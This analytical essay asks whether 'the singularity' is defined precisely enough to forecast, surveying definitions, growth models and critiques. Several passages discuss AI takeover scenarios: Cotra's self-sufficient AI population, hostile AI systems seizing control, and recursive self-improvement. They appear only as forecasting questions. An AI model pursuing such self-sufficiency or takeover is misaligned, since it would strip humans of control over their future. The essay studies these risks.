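# Whether the technological singularity is defined well enough to forecast

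## What people have meant by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, caused by technology, after which life no longer follows familiar patterns. In most versions, artificial intelligence becomes more capable than people, or begins to improve itself, and change speeds up until nobody can follow it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers named the idea, and engineers, economists and company heads have since predicted dates for it. People have used the word for several different things, and whether a predicted date can be right or wrong depends on which meaning is used.

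The word came from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, it means a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. For example, 1 divided by x climbs from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, and it has no value when x is zero. Physicists' equations fail in the same way at the centre of a black hole. That centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary that no light or information can escape from inside. Some writers on technology borrowed the idea of a quantity heading towards infinity, while others borrowed the idea of a horizon that hides what lies beyond it.

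### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest well-known use of the term is in Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann, titled *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. The wording is Ulam's, not von Neumann's, and it comes as an aside, just after a remark that people might one day stop caring about science. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date. In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. Close to such a point, a function doesn't simply grow but comes as near as you like to every possible value. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether either man meant the phrase that strictly.

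The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later versions of the singularity rely on, though he never used the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The last step has a gap, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how long the design takes or whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last. The chain of improvements could therefore slow down instead of speeding up.

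Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his 1983 piece from the magazine *Omni*, where he predicted intelligences greater than our own, followed by a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought science-fiction writers could already no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

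Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard form in a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It lists four routes to that point: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the human user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

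Hanson (1998) invited comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In the open discussion that followed, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, narrowed his claim further to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point concerns speed or the runaway that he described throughout his 1993 talk.

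Speed is what the inventor Ray Kurzweil put first. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular, and Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes its definition: a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This is a period and not a point, and the quoted words do not require that any machine be smarter than a person. (Danaylov's list in fact has sixteen definitions. He left the seventeenth for the reader to fill in.)

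### Four claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on the first page of his book *Superintelligence*, in the chapter "Past developments and present capabilities", that his subject was not the "miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'". But these notions fall fairly cleanly into four claims about the future.

One meaning is that some quantity, such as economic output or computing power, rises at an ever faster rate. In the strict mathematical version, it reaches infinity on a particular date. Kurzweil's definition and the conversation that Ulam remembered are both close to this meaning, though neither involves infinite growth.

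Good's claim is about feedback in which machines improve machines. An intelligence explosion in this sense is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that years of advances happen in months or less.

"The singularity" has also meant a point beyond which forecasters can't predict what will happen, which is a claim about forecasters as much as about machines. Vinge's comparison to a black hole illustrates this meaning.

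In the last meaning, the singularity is simply the arrival of an AI smarter than people. Vinge treated this arrival as the cause of the horizon, which is why the two meanings so often appear together.

Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, had already split the field into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one, and noticed that the core claims support one another while the strong ones contradict one another. For example, somebody might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which nobody can say anything about 2099. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because machines that design machines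 should outpace Moore's law. Yudkowsky has no separate school for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but arrival is worth separating because it is the only one of the four meanings that somebody could, in principle, confirm by examining a single machine.

An imagined history makes the differences easier to see. In 2031, a set of narrow programs takes over designing chips and writing AI software. None of them could run a school or argue a court case, but each generation shortens the work on the next, and for two years AI research moves ten times as fast as before. Then the easy ideas run out and research slows to its earlier pace. In 2041, a laboratory switches on a system that outperforms every living person at every intellectual task. It needs as much electricity as a city, and only a dozen copies ever run. The world economy keeps growing at 3% a year. By 2052, governments are taking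 the dozen systems' advice on diplomacy, alliances shift for reasons no human analyst can reconstruct, and professional forecasters do no better than chance, while economic growth remains at 3%.

In this invented history, the singularity came in 2031 on the feedback meaning, in 2041 on the arrival meaning, and in 2052 on the horizon meaning, and it never came on the growth meaning. Four people who had each predicted "the singularity by 2045" could agree about what happened and still disagree about whose prediction was right. Someone who thinks that arrival would set off everything else within months will find this history far-fetched, but that belief is a further claim about the world that needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from any of the definitions.

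Some writers avoid the choice by combining several requirements. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history that is triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This is clearer than leaving the meaning open, but it makes the event less likely than any of its parts. A forecaster who gives each of the four conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, has to give all four together only a 24% chance.

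### Shapes of growth

Writers on the singularity frequently describe change as "exponential", often using the word loosely. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the percentage rate stays constant, as with money earning a fixed rate of compound interest. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising without limit. The table tracks four made-up quantities that all start at 60.

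| Year | Linear: adds 60 a decade | Exponential: doubles each decade | Superexponential: ×2, then ×4, ×8 and so on | Superexponential: hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 75 |
| 20 | 180 | 240 | 480 | 100 |
| 30 | 240 | 480 | 3,840 | 150 |
| 40 | 300 | 960 | 61,440 | 300 |
| 50 | 360 | 1,920 | 1,966,080 | infinite |

Only the last column, the hyperbolic one, contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponential column eventually exceeds any number you choose, but its value is finite in every year and no year is special. Even the third column of quantities, which grows far faster than the exponential, never reaches infinity on any date. The hyperbolic column does, although it looks the least remarkable for forty years and only catches up with the linear column at year 40. The clue is its percentage growth per decade, which rises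 from 25 to 33 to 50 to 100. So anyone looking for this kind of growth in real data has to measure how the growth rate changes, which is much harder than measuring how big something has become.

Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but an exponential curve, taken literally, has no singularity. He meant the phrase as an image rather than an equation, so no equation supports a date taken from it.

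### When, and how fast

AI forecasters distinguish between timelines and take-off, which the term "the singularity" tends to merge. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Take-off is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence, and its speed is measured by the time between two stated thresholds.

Timelines and take-off speeds can vary independently. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to match human researchers in 2030 and to surpass all of humanity's combined research effort in 2050, while another expects the same two events in 2045 and 2046. The first forecaster has the shorter timeline but the slower take-off. Evidence that changes one estimate may not change the other. For example, a surprisingly good new model is a reason to expect the first event sooner, but by itself it is weak evidence about the gap between the two events.

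Vinge's 1993 talk contains both a timeline forecast and a take-off forecast. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also guessed about take-off, expecting the human era to end "shortly after" and wondering what might have happened "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough. He based the timeline on trends in computer hardware, but admitted that he had only analogies for the aftermath, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

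### What a forecast has to contain

A forecast that can turn out right or wrong needs a quantity or an event, a threshold, a date or a probability (preferably both), and a way to check. "There is a 10% chance that the World Bank will report growth in world output above 20% for some year before 2050" has all of these. The forecast may be foolish, but anyone will be able to check it in 2051. "The singularity will arrive by 2045" has only a date.

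Vinge had written that progress would become much more rapid. In 1998, Hanson asked what quantity Vinge meant by "progress" and offered the growth rate of world product as one candidate.

Good's forecast was more specific than most. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which gives an event, a deadline and a rough probability. He did not say who would judge whether a machine had far surpassed all human intellectual activity, or by what test. That hardly mattered in 2000, because no machine was anywhere near this threshold, but the vagueness starts to matter as machines get close to it.

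Vinge was much more precise about when the singularity would happen than about what would count as reaching it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was people working with computers, and in the same talk he said that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If such a test were the criterion, that route would already have produced superhuman intelligence by 1993, twelve years before the start of his predicted range.

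AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, notes that people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Technology leaders have started using it again, now to describe something already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his short essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on June 10, 2025, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported this as a claim that humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and described a heated debate about it on social media.

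The essay is more guarded than that. Altman wrote that AI tools were helping people do AI research faster. He said this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He wrote that humanity was "close to" digital superintelligence, not that it had arrived. He also described growth as a smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but this is true of every point on an exponential curve, so it cannot distinguish 2025 from any other year. He placed his readers beyond the event horizon, yet still told them what the 2030s would probably be like. He did not say how fast AI research must be for take-off to begin, so in June 2025 a critic had nothing to measure that could prove him wrong.

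## The case that the concept is too vague to forecast

Critics who call the singularity too vague to forecast may have any of four complaints in mind. The word has several meanings. Writers explain it with equally unclear terms, such as "superintelligence". There is no agreed observation that would show whether it had happened. And on Vinge's reading the word refers to something unpredictable, so predicting it looks contradictory. Some of these complaints are much easier to answer than others.

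### Several meanings

A term can be hard to use in a forecast because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has two clear meanings, the side of a river and a place that keeps money. "Tall" has one meaning but is vague because it has no definite boundary, so two people looking at the same man can disagree about whether he is tall. Ambiguity is the lesser problem, because a speaker can remove it by saying which meaning is intended. "The singularity" can mean runaway growth, machines that improve machines, a horizon beyond which we can't foresee the future, or the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but this ambiguity alone doesn't make any of the four impossible to forecast.

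People often don't say what they mean by "singularity" until somebody objects. In the debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the novelist Ramez Naam insisted that a singularity is a division by zero, where a value jumps to infinity, and that smarter-than-human AI would not be one. George Dvorsky, who was convinced that such AI would come, answered that nobody was claiming it would go to infinity, only to something very high fairly quickly. He had been using the word in the horizon sense, to mean a blind spot in our predictions. Naam also thought that the loose usage encouraged magical reasoning, in which the singularity would take care of illness, poverty and climate change. They never agreed on how hard superintelligence would be to build, but both wanted to replace the word with more specific terms.

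The ambiguity does the most harm when someone uses evidence for one meaning of "singularity" to support another. For example, a chart of rising computing power supports a claim about growth, but an audience may conclude from it that machines will soon outthink people. Forecasters can avoid this by stating one meaning at the start and keeping to it.

### Unclear terms inside the definition

Defining the singularity doesn't help much if the definition is as obscure as the word. Vinge explained the singularity in terms of superhuman intelligence, and later writers have often used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, but both terms also need explaining.

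According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised "AGI" in 2002. Goertzel loosely defined it as systems with a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. This definition doesn't specify what degree is reasonable or how many contexts are enough. OpenAI has defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while the AI researcher François Chollet looks for a system that learns new skills efficiently. A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail the other two.

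The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. The fuzziness did no harm while AGI was far off. But AI has become much better than people at some tasks while staying much worse at others, so years could separate the dates on which it meets different definitions. If it had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met them all at about the same time. Toner noted in 2026 that serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade or more away. She considers "superintelligence" just as fuzzy, but still far enough from present systems to be useful for pointing in a general direction.

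No science defines all of its terms, but a forecaster needs definitions that end in something people can observe. Definitions that rely on "intelligence" have trouble meeting this requirement, because researchers disagree about how to put intelligence on a scale. Some forecasts can avoid the term. A forecast of runaway growth can use published figures for economic output, and a forecast of machines improving machines can use the pace of AI research. The objection is strongest against the arrival meaning, since nobody can say when a machine smarter than people has arrived without saying what "smarter" means.

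### No agreed sign that it has happened

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that nobody could recognise the milestone. The essay is about AGI, but its argument applies equally to any singularity that is supposed to begin with AGI. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and because the effects on the war and on world politics came quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AGI will have neither an unmistakable arrival nor such quick effects.

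Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a fault in each. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, refer to AI's impact on the world. They object that this impact isn't a property of an AI system, because it also depends on other inventions and on what institutions allow. For instance, if society refuses to let AI run large medical experiments on people, no AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher, however capable it is. Other definitions refer to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Such understanding is hard to observe, and developers keep building systems that pass the tests for it without having it. The most common definitions refer to performance on tests. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and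 computer science. But developers can train a system to do well on such exams without making it useful for anything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could decide only in retrospect that a system had been AGI. Even then, the date can be hard to choose. *AGI is Here*, an online essay, calls current models "minimum viable AGI", but its author wonders whether the right moment was earlier, perhaps when Anthropic released Opus 4 or OpenAI released GPT-5. Altman, quoted in AI Magazine (2025), thinks it matters much less whether people "declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" than whether the rate of progress continues. If people could reasonably declare AGI in either year, the date depends on their preferences as well as on the machines.

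However, Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly writing for businesses and policymakers, who have to decide what to do on the day a company announces AGI. A forecaster can wait to learn whether a prediction came true. People forecast recessions, for example, even though economists usually identify the start of one months after it began. Most forecasts are about the state of the world, so it also doesn't matter to a forecaster that "AI outperforms people at most valuable work" describes the world and not a machine in a laboratory.

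Much of the essay also consists of predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity and computing did, and they expect no sudden change in the balance of power between countries. They could hardly deny that a sudden transformation is coming without knowing what one would look like. They accept a marked change in the growth rate of GDP (a country's total output) as a good proxy for whatever fundamental economic change a person cares about.

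They doubt that AI's ability to improve itself could speed up without limit, because of bottlenecks such as computing costs and the slow collection of real-world data. But they also concede that they could be wrong, and they think early warning systems are important. They add that AGI could exist while this kind of self-improvement was still far off, or the other way round. So their argument is strong against treating an announcement of AGI as a milestone, but much weaker against forecasting economic growth or the speed of AI research.

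### Unpredictable by definition

Even if the singularity is the point where all our models fail, a model could still predict when it will arrive, though not what comes after it. A court reporter might say that a jury will probably return by Friday but have no idea what the verdict will be. Similarly, someone could forecast that the singularity will arrive in the 2040s without claiming to know anything about life after it.

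Anyone who includes unforeseeable outcomes in the definition of the singularity, as Transpolitica does, can't consistently promise that it will cure ageing or end poverty.

It is harder to say how anyone would know that the horizon had arrived. The essayist Blake Elias points out that scientists discard models all the time, perhaps because they have found a more accurate or simpler one. He also asks how anyone would judge whether "human affairs, as we know them", in Ulam's phrase, had continued. Ordinary life has always been partly unpredictable, so a forecaster would have to specify how much worse predictions must become before the horizon counts as reached.

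A standing panel of forecasters could test the horizon meaning of the singularity, though clumsily. Every January, the panel would answer the same hundred questions about the world five years ahead, on subjects like crop yields, elections and life expectancy. If its answers beat simple guesses until 2040 and never did so again, that would be evidence of a horizon. But the cause might be a war or a plague, so the definition would also need a way to tell whether machine intelligence was responsible.

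### A trilemma, and a quarrel over acceleration

One philosophical critic uses the lack of an agreed definition to present "singularitarians" with a trilemma, a choice between three unpleasant options. Singularitarians believe that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act deliberately to make sure it benefits humanity, or at least does no harm. Both beliefs depend on the concept of a singularity, which must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all.

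- **Literal.** The singularity is a point where an equation gives an infinite or undefined answer. Such points appear in theories but probably never in nature. A simple formula for water circling a drain, for example, sets its speed equal to a constant divided by its distance from the centre. At the centre the distance is zero, so the formula gives an infinite speed, which no real water reaches.
- **Metaphorical.** The singularity is some technological event or phase that radically alters civilisation, usually before the middle of this century. Believers tend to argue for it by saying that technology has long been accelerating and will continue to do so for decades. But growth on an S-shaped curve also looks exponential at first, before it levels off. The same data fit both curves, so they can't show that the believers are right.
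- **Nonsensical.** In this case both beliefs are meaningless. No observation could show them to be false, so they are pseudoscience.

The critic concludes that people should drop the concept altogether, while allowing that superhuman machines might still be possible.

The literal option is more defensible than it looks. Water near a drain speeds up roughly as the formula predicts until it gets very close to the centre. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined a machine that designs a successor in two years, with the successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. That successor would take one year to do the same, the next would take six months, and infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would stop this process. If they stopped it after ten rounds, slightly less than four years would have passed, and the last machine would be about 1,000 times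 as fast as the first and 2.6 times as intelligent. Most people would find that extraordinary, even though nothing had become infinite.

The critic replies that a case like this is no longer literal, so the objection to metaphors applies to it. But that objection is about evidence, not meaning. To say that we can't tell from the data which of two curves is right, you have to know what each curve predicts. The curves also diverge later, so later data could settle the question. And even if growth must eventually level off, it could do so just above human ability or far beyond it. Anyone who can clearly state a literal or metaphorical version therefore doesn't have to accept that the word is nonsense.

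The philosopher Alfred Nordmann also attacked the evidence more than the definition. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he denied that technological progress had been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the introduction of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, chiefly the spread of computing and the contraceptive pill. He accused singularitarians of extending Moore's law indefinitely and then applying it to biology and brain science.

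The people he was criticising could answer that computing power had grown exponentially for his whole life. Both sides could be right, because he was counting changes that mattered in ordinary lives while they were counting transistors. Nobody can settle whether "technology is accelerating" until somebody chooses a quantity to measure. Hanson asked Vinge to choose one in 1998.

One forecast that Nordmann mocked did choose a quantity, the speed at which people can send information from the brain to a computer. It was 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later, and enthusiasts argued that if progress continued at this rate, the connection would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they were ignoring how hard a person has to concentrate to send each bit. He had good reason to doubt the forecast, but it was specific enough for anyone to check, because it had a threshold and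 a date.

Nordmann's last complaint was that fantasies about the future distract people from the problems that technology is already causing. In *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, Ugar (2025) similarly argues that ethicists should be working on problems such as algorithmic bias instead. But deciding how much attention a possible event deserves requires a forecast, because it depends partly on how likely the event is and how soon it might happen.

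### Definite enough to reject

The philosopher David Thorstad has stated the singularity hypothesis more carefully than most of its supporters, although he thinks it is false. His version in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which follows an earlier survey, has three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

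In Thorstad's account, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The growth is exponential or even hyperbolic, and it has to continue for a long time. Slow exponential growth isn't enough, because at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. The discontinuity comes when machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and have firm control of humanity's future. To illustrate the gap, he cites Chalmers, who considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

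Because the claim is this specific, Thorstad can raise specific objections to it. He gives five:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work became instant and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times faster.
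- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements.

These objections make sense only if the hypothesis means something, but a claim can be clear enough to argue about and still too vague to score as a forecast. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, but its meaning becomes a problem again when he discusses computer chips, whose transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. He suspects that many readers will find it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over the same period, and asks anyone who believes it to explain what "intelligence" means here.

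The definition Thorstad uses also needs an explanation of how to measure intelligence. A panel meeting in 2050 to decide whether machines had become a thousand times more intelligent than the average person would have to know what to count. In a footnote, Thorstad suggests Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, but he leaves readers free to choose another measure. His version of the hypothesis clearly specifies what sort of growth to expect, but it has no agreed unit and no date.

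A stricter definition also makes the hypothesis easier to reject. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, answers recent philosophical critics by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement might still change AI systems in ways that matter for safety "in a short span of time". That claim is easier to believe than Thorstad's version, but a forecaster still has to specify how short the time is and how big the change is.

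### Replacing the word with a question

Forecasters can answer the charge of vagueness by dropping the vague word and asking a precise question. Ajeya Cotra, who works on whether AI systems could take over the world, did this at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She disagreed with people who said AGI had already arrived, but didn't think the argument was very interesting. She proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead. She meant a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

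Such a population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and keep the power on throughout. Cotra thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find this view absolutely crazy, and she saw that as an advantage of her definition because it exposes real disagreements about the future. Toner similarly advises anyone who expects AI to cause a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why.

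The counter-reply is that the precise question may no longer be about what mattered. Suppose somebody fears that people will lose control of their future, and a forecaster asks instead whether AI will pass a set of university exams. If AI passes them a few years later, the forecaster can score the prediction exactly, but the person who was afraid has learned very little about whether people will lose control.

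It isn't always obvious whether a substitute has this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept GDP growth as a proxy for fundamental economic change. Toner reports that some of those who have thought most about the question think huge transformations might not show up in dramatic economic figures, and she finds other indicators, such as energy use, more helpful.

Cotra's milestone is closer to what worries her, since hostile AI systems that killed everyone would die out too unless they were already self-sufficient. But nobody can test for self-sufficiency by removing all the people. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do occasional tasks, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. The milestone could also come too late to serve as a warning, because AI systems might take control of the world while they still needed people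 for physical work. Cotra considered asking directly whether AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, but thought this would be more confusing, partly because it isn't clear what counts as a takeover.

Any question that replaces "the singularity" therefore has to pass three tests:

- **Is it precise?** Two people who knew all the relevant facts should give the same answer.
- **Is it measurable?** Somebody must be able to obtain those facts by the time the forecast is due.
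- **Does it track the event people care about?** If the answer is yes, the event should have happened, and if the answer is no, it should not have.

The exam question is precise and measurable but tracks very little, while Cotra's question tracks one important danger fairly well but is very hard to measure. People also care about different events. An economist may want to know whether growth will accelerate sharply, and a safety researcher whether people will stay in control, so a substitute question that is good for one could be useless for the other.

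## Growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date

Only one meaning of the singularity comes with an equation. The strict version of the growth meaning describes a finite-time singularity, in which some quantity rises so fast that it reaches infinity on a particular date. This definition is precise, because anybody who has the equation and the starting figures will calculate the same date. But hardly anybody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so it isn't obvious what such a date is a forecast of.

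### Why the equation reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the current level. Hyperbolic growth needs only a small change to this rule, which is that the increase is proportional to a power of the current level, and that the power is greater than 1. If A is the level, k is a constant and p is the exponent, then A rises at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^p

When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly increase, so the percentage growth rate doubles.

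To find out when A reaches infinity, add up the time it takes over each small step of the climb. A tiny rise of dA takes dA / (k × A^p) years. The sum of all these times, from the starting level upwards without end, is

time to infinity = 1 / ((p − 1) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start, written as a fraction. This holds only if p is greater than 1. Otherwise the sum has no finite total and A never reaches infinity.

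The hyperbolic column in the earlier table of growth shapes had an exponent of 2 and started at 60, growing at 2% a year. The formula gives 1 / (1 × 0.02), or 50 years. You can check this without calculus by adding up the doubling times. The first doubling, from 60 to 120, takes 25 years. By then the growth rate has doubled to 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that takes 6.25, and the total approaches 50.

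The date depends heavily on the exponent. If growth starts at 2% a year, the date is 100 years away with an exponent of 1.5, 500 years away with 1.1, and 5,000 years away with 1.01.

The date also depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as what "doubling time" means. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI software with an exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, in an illustration that it says is not a forecast. Growth reaches infinity in 16.65 months if "doubling time" means how long a doubling would take at the starting growth rate, but in 19 months if it means how long the first doubling takes as growth accelerates.

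### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* giving the date when they calculated world population would reach infinity. Animals in a limited space compete for food, so their growth usually slows as their numbers rise. But people can communicate and cooperate, so they suggested that a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster.

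They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The fitted curve corresponds to an exponent p of about 2.01 in the growth equation. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The denominator reaches zero in 2026.87, or about Friday, 13 November 2026. The engineers gave this date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the formula and the evidence available in their day.

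The engineers had a serious purpose, even though later writers have assumed that the date was a joke. They wanted societies to hold population steady by limiting families to slightly more than two children.

The table compares their formula with the actual figures. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average up to the next date in the table.

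| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth from the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 29% | 0.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | | |

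For over thirty years the formula seemed accurate, and if anything its predictions were too low. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. Soon afterwards it fell below the formula's predictions. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the model, dates the divergence to around 2000.

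The population's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and had fallen behind the formula by the 1980s, while the total was still well ahead. A population that is ahead of the formula can stay ahead for years after its growth has become too slow, so the growth rate is a better test of hyperbolic growth than the total.

In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Li and colleagues noted that world population was still finite. If it remains finite after that date, this alone would not refute the fit, because the engineers' margin of error runs into 2032. But the population figures already refute it. If you move the date to the end of that margin and keep the rest of the formula, it still gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the real number.

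The engineers had expected overcrowding, rather than hunger, to eventually threaten people. Instead, people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children.

### From population to world output

The economist Kremer gave a reason for the old pattern. The effort needed to invent something doesn't depend on how many people use it, and a larger population has more potential inventors, so it should make faster technical progress. For most of history, better technology made populations larger rather than richer, because they grew until they had used up the extra food. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population grows as fast as technology allows, then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with an exponent of 2.

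Kremer's data run from 1,000,000 BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. Population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Over the whole period, each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The ancient figures are rough, but Kremer found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates. He also tested the mechanism by comparing regions that had no contact before 1500. Larger regions, which would have started with more people, had made faster technical progress.

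Kremer didn't predict a date, but if you apply his relationship to the 1960 population, growth starts at about 1.6% a year and the population becomes infinite 63 years later, in 2023. He said in a footnote that the simple model would reach infinity without the demographic transition, the change to smaller families as incomes rise. His fuller model includes this transition, so population growth eventually falls while technology and incomes keep improving. The statistics were still unclear in 1993. One test found little sign of a break around 1970, but a version that weighted the data differently did find one. He argued that the recent slowdown was different anyway, because it was caused by rising incomes rather than the wars and epidemics behind earlier slowdowns.

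The demographic transition may also reconcile two trends in economic history. World output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), standard theories of growth can account for both trends once they include the transition. More output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. When richer parents began having fewer children, more output no longer led to more people.

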